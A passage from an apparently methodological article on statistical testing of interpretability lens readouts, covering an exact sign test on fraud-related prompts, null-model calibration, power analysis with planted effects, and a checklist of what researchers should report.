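|---|---|---|
| Suspicious claim positive | 2 | 12 |
| Suspicious claim negative | 1 | 25 |

The 27 pairs with the same result for both claims don't favour either side. In the other 13, the suspicious claim alone was positive 12 times and the control once. If the signs of fraud made no difference, each of these 13 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 8,192 possible sequences of 13 tosses, 14 have at least 12 heads and another 14 have at least 12 tails. The exact two-sided p-value is

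28 / 8,192 ≈ 0.0034

The auditor doesn't need to correct for the search, because they ran only one test, on prompts not used in the search. But the test requires the 40 pairs to be independent, so they can't be rewordings of a few original claims.

This p-value is only slightly smaller than 0.0061, but it supports a much better claim, that signs of fraud make a fraud-related readout more likely at this layer and position. The rate was 35% for suspicious claims and 7.5% for controls, a difference of 27.5 percentage points with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 12 to 43. The readout missed 26 of the 40 suspicious claims, so the auditor couldn't clear a claim just because it produced no fraud-related readout.

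The controls also show that the earlier null underestimates false positives. Random vectors gave a positive readout 0.6% of the time. At that rate, 40 controls would produce about 0.24 positives on average, but three were positive. Ordinary expense claims apparently raise fraud-related tokens, perhaps because both involve money and rules. With random vectors as the only baseline, this topic effect would have looked like evidence that the model had noticed fraud.

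### Checking the test where the answer is known

A small p-value can come from a bad null, which test runs with absent and planted effects can reveal.

For the fraud search, the auditor could take 400 new prompts with no connection to fraud and compute a corrected p-value for each as if it were the real prompt. About 20 should have a corrected p-value of 0.05 or less. A count between about 12 and 28 would be compatible with a true rate of 5%, while a count of 60 would show that the null is too narrow.

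These test prompts should come from a different source than the null draws. If the null consists of Gaussian vectors and the auditor checks it with more Gaussian vectors, it will pass even if real activations behave quite differently. Fulcher and colleagues found that the standard method's worst false-positive rates depended on the test data, rising from about a quarter to 37% in mice and 36% in humans when the random maps were as smooth as typical gene data.

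A correct test at the 5% level can have a false-positive rate below 5% because counts, such as the number of fraud tokens, take only a few values. If noise produces three or more fraud tokens 8% of the time and four or more 0.6% of the time, the test can reject only at four or more, so its false-positive rate is 0.6%. Using the tokens' average score instead of a count would avoid the resulting loss of sensitivity.

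Planted effects measure how often the test detects a real effect. In the audit of the brain-response model TRIBE v2, Strawa recovered the planted visual maps almost perfectly. This makes the later finding that TRIBE v2 has no map of visual angle more convincing, because a faulty analysis would have missed the planted maps too.

But Strawa planted the maps at full strength, so recovering them is only weak evidence that the analysis would detect a faint one. Four runs without a map are also too few to measure a false-positive rate. With one significant result in four, the true rate for that test could be from about 1% to 81%.

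Researchers using a lens can easily plant effects of several strengths. The table gives the expected results if the score is normally distributed and the planted effect raises it by a given number of standard deviations. Both columns use a one-sided 5% test, and the last applies a Bonferroni correction for 500 cells.

| Increase in score | Detected in one fixed cell | Detected in a search of 500 cells |
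|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 26% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 64% | 4% |
| 3 | 91% | 24% |
| 4 | 99% | 61% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Testing a cell chosen beforehand would usually detect an effect of three standard deviations, but a corrected search would miss it three times out of four. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent fraud, unless the researchers have shown that the search would have detected an effect of a relevant size.

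### What to report

- The claim, the statistic and any word list, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the readouts.
- The lens, including its treatment of the final normalisation, and the model and layer it came from.
- What the null randomises, what it keeps fixed, and how many different draws it can produce.
- The number of draws B and the number b that matched or beat the real result, as well as p.
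- Every layer, position, prompt set, word list and cut-off the researchers tried, including those that led nowhere.
- The correction for the search, with p-values before and after it.
- The number of independent units, such as documents or scenarios, rather than the number of tokens.
- The size of the effect on data that played no part in the selection, with a confidence interval.
- The false-positive rate on realistic data without the effect, and the detection rate for planted effects of several sizes.
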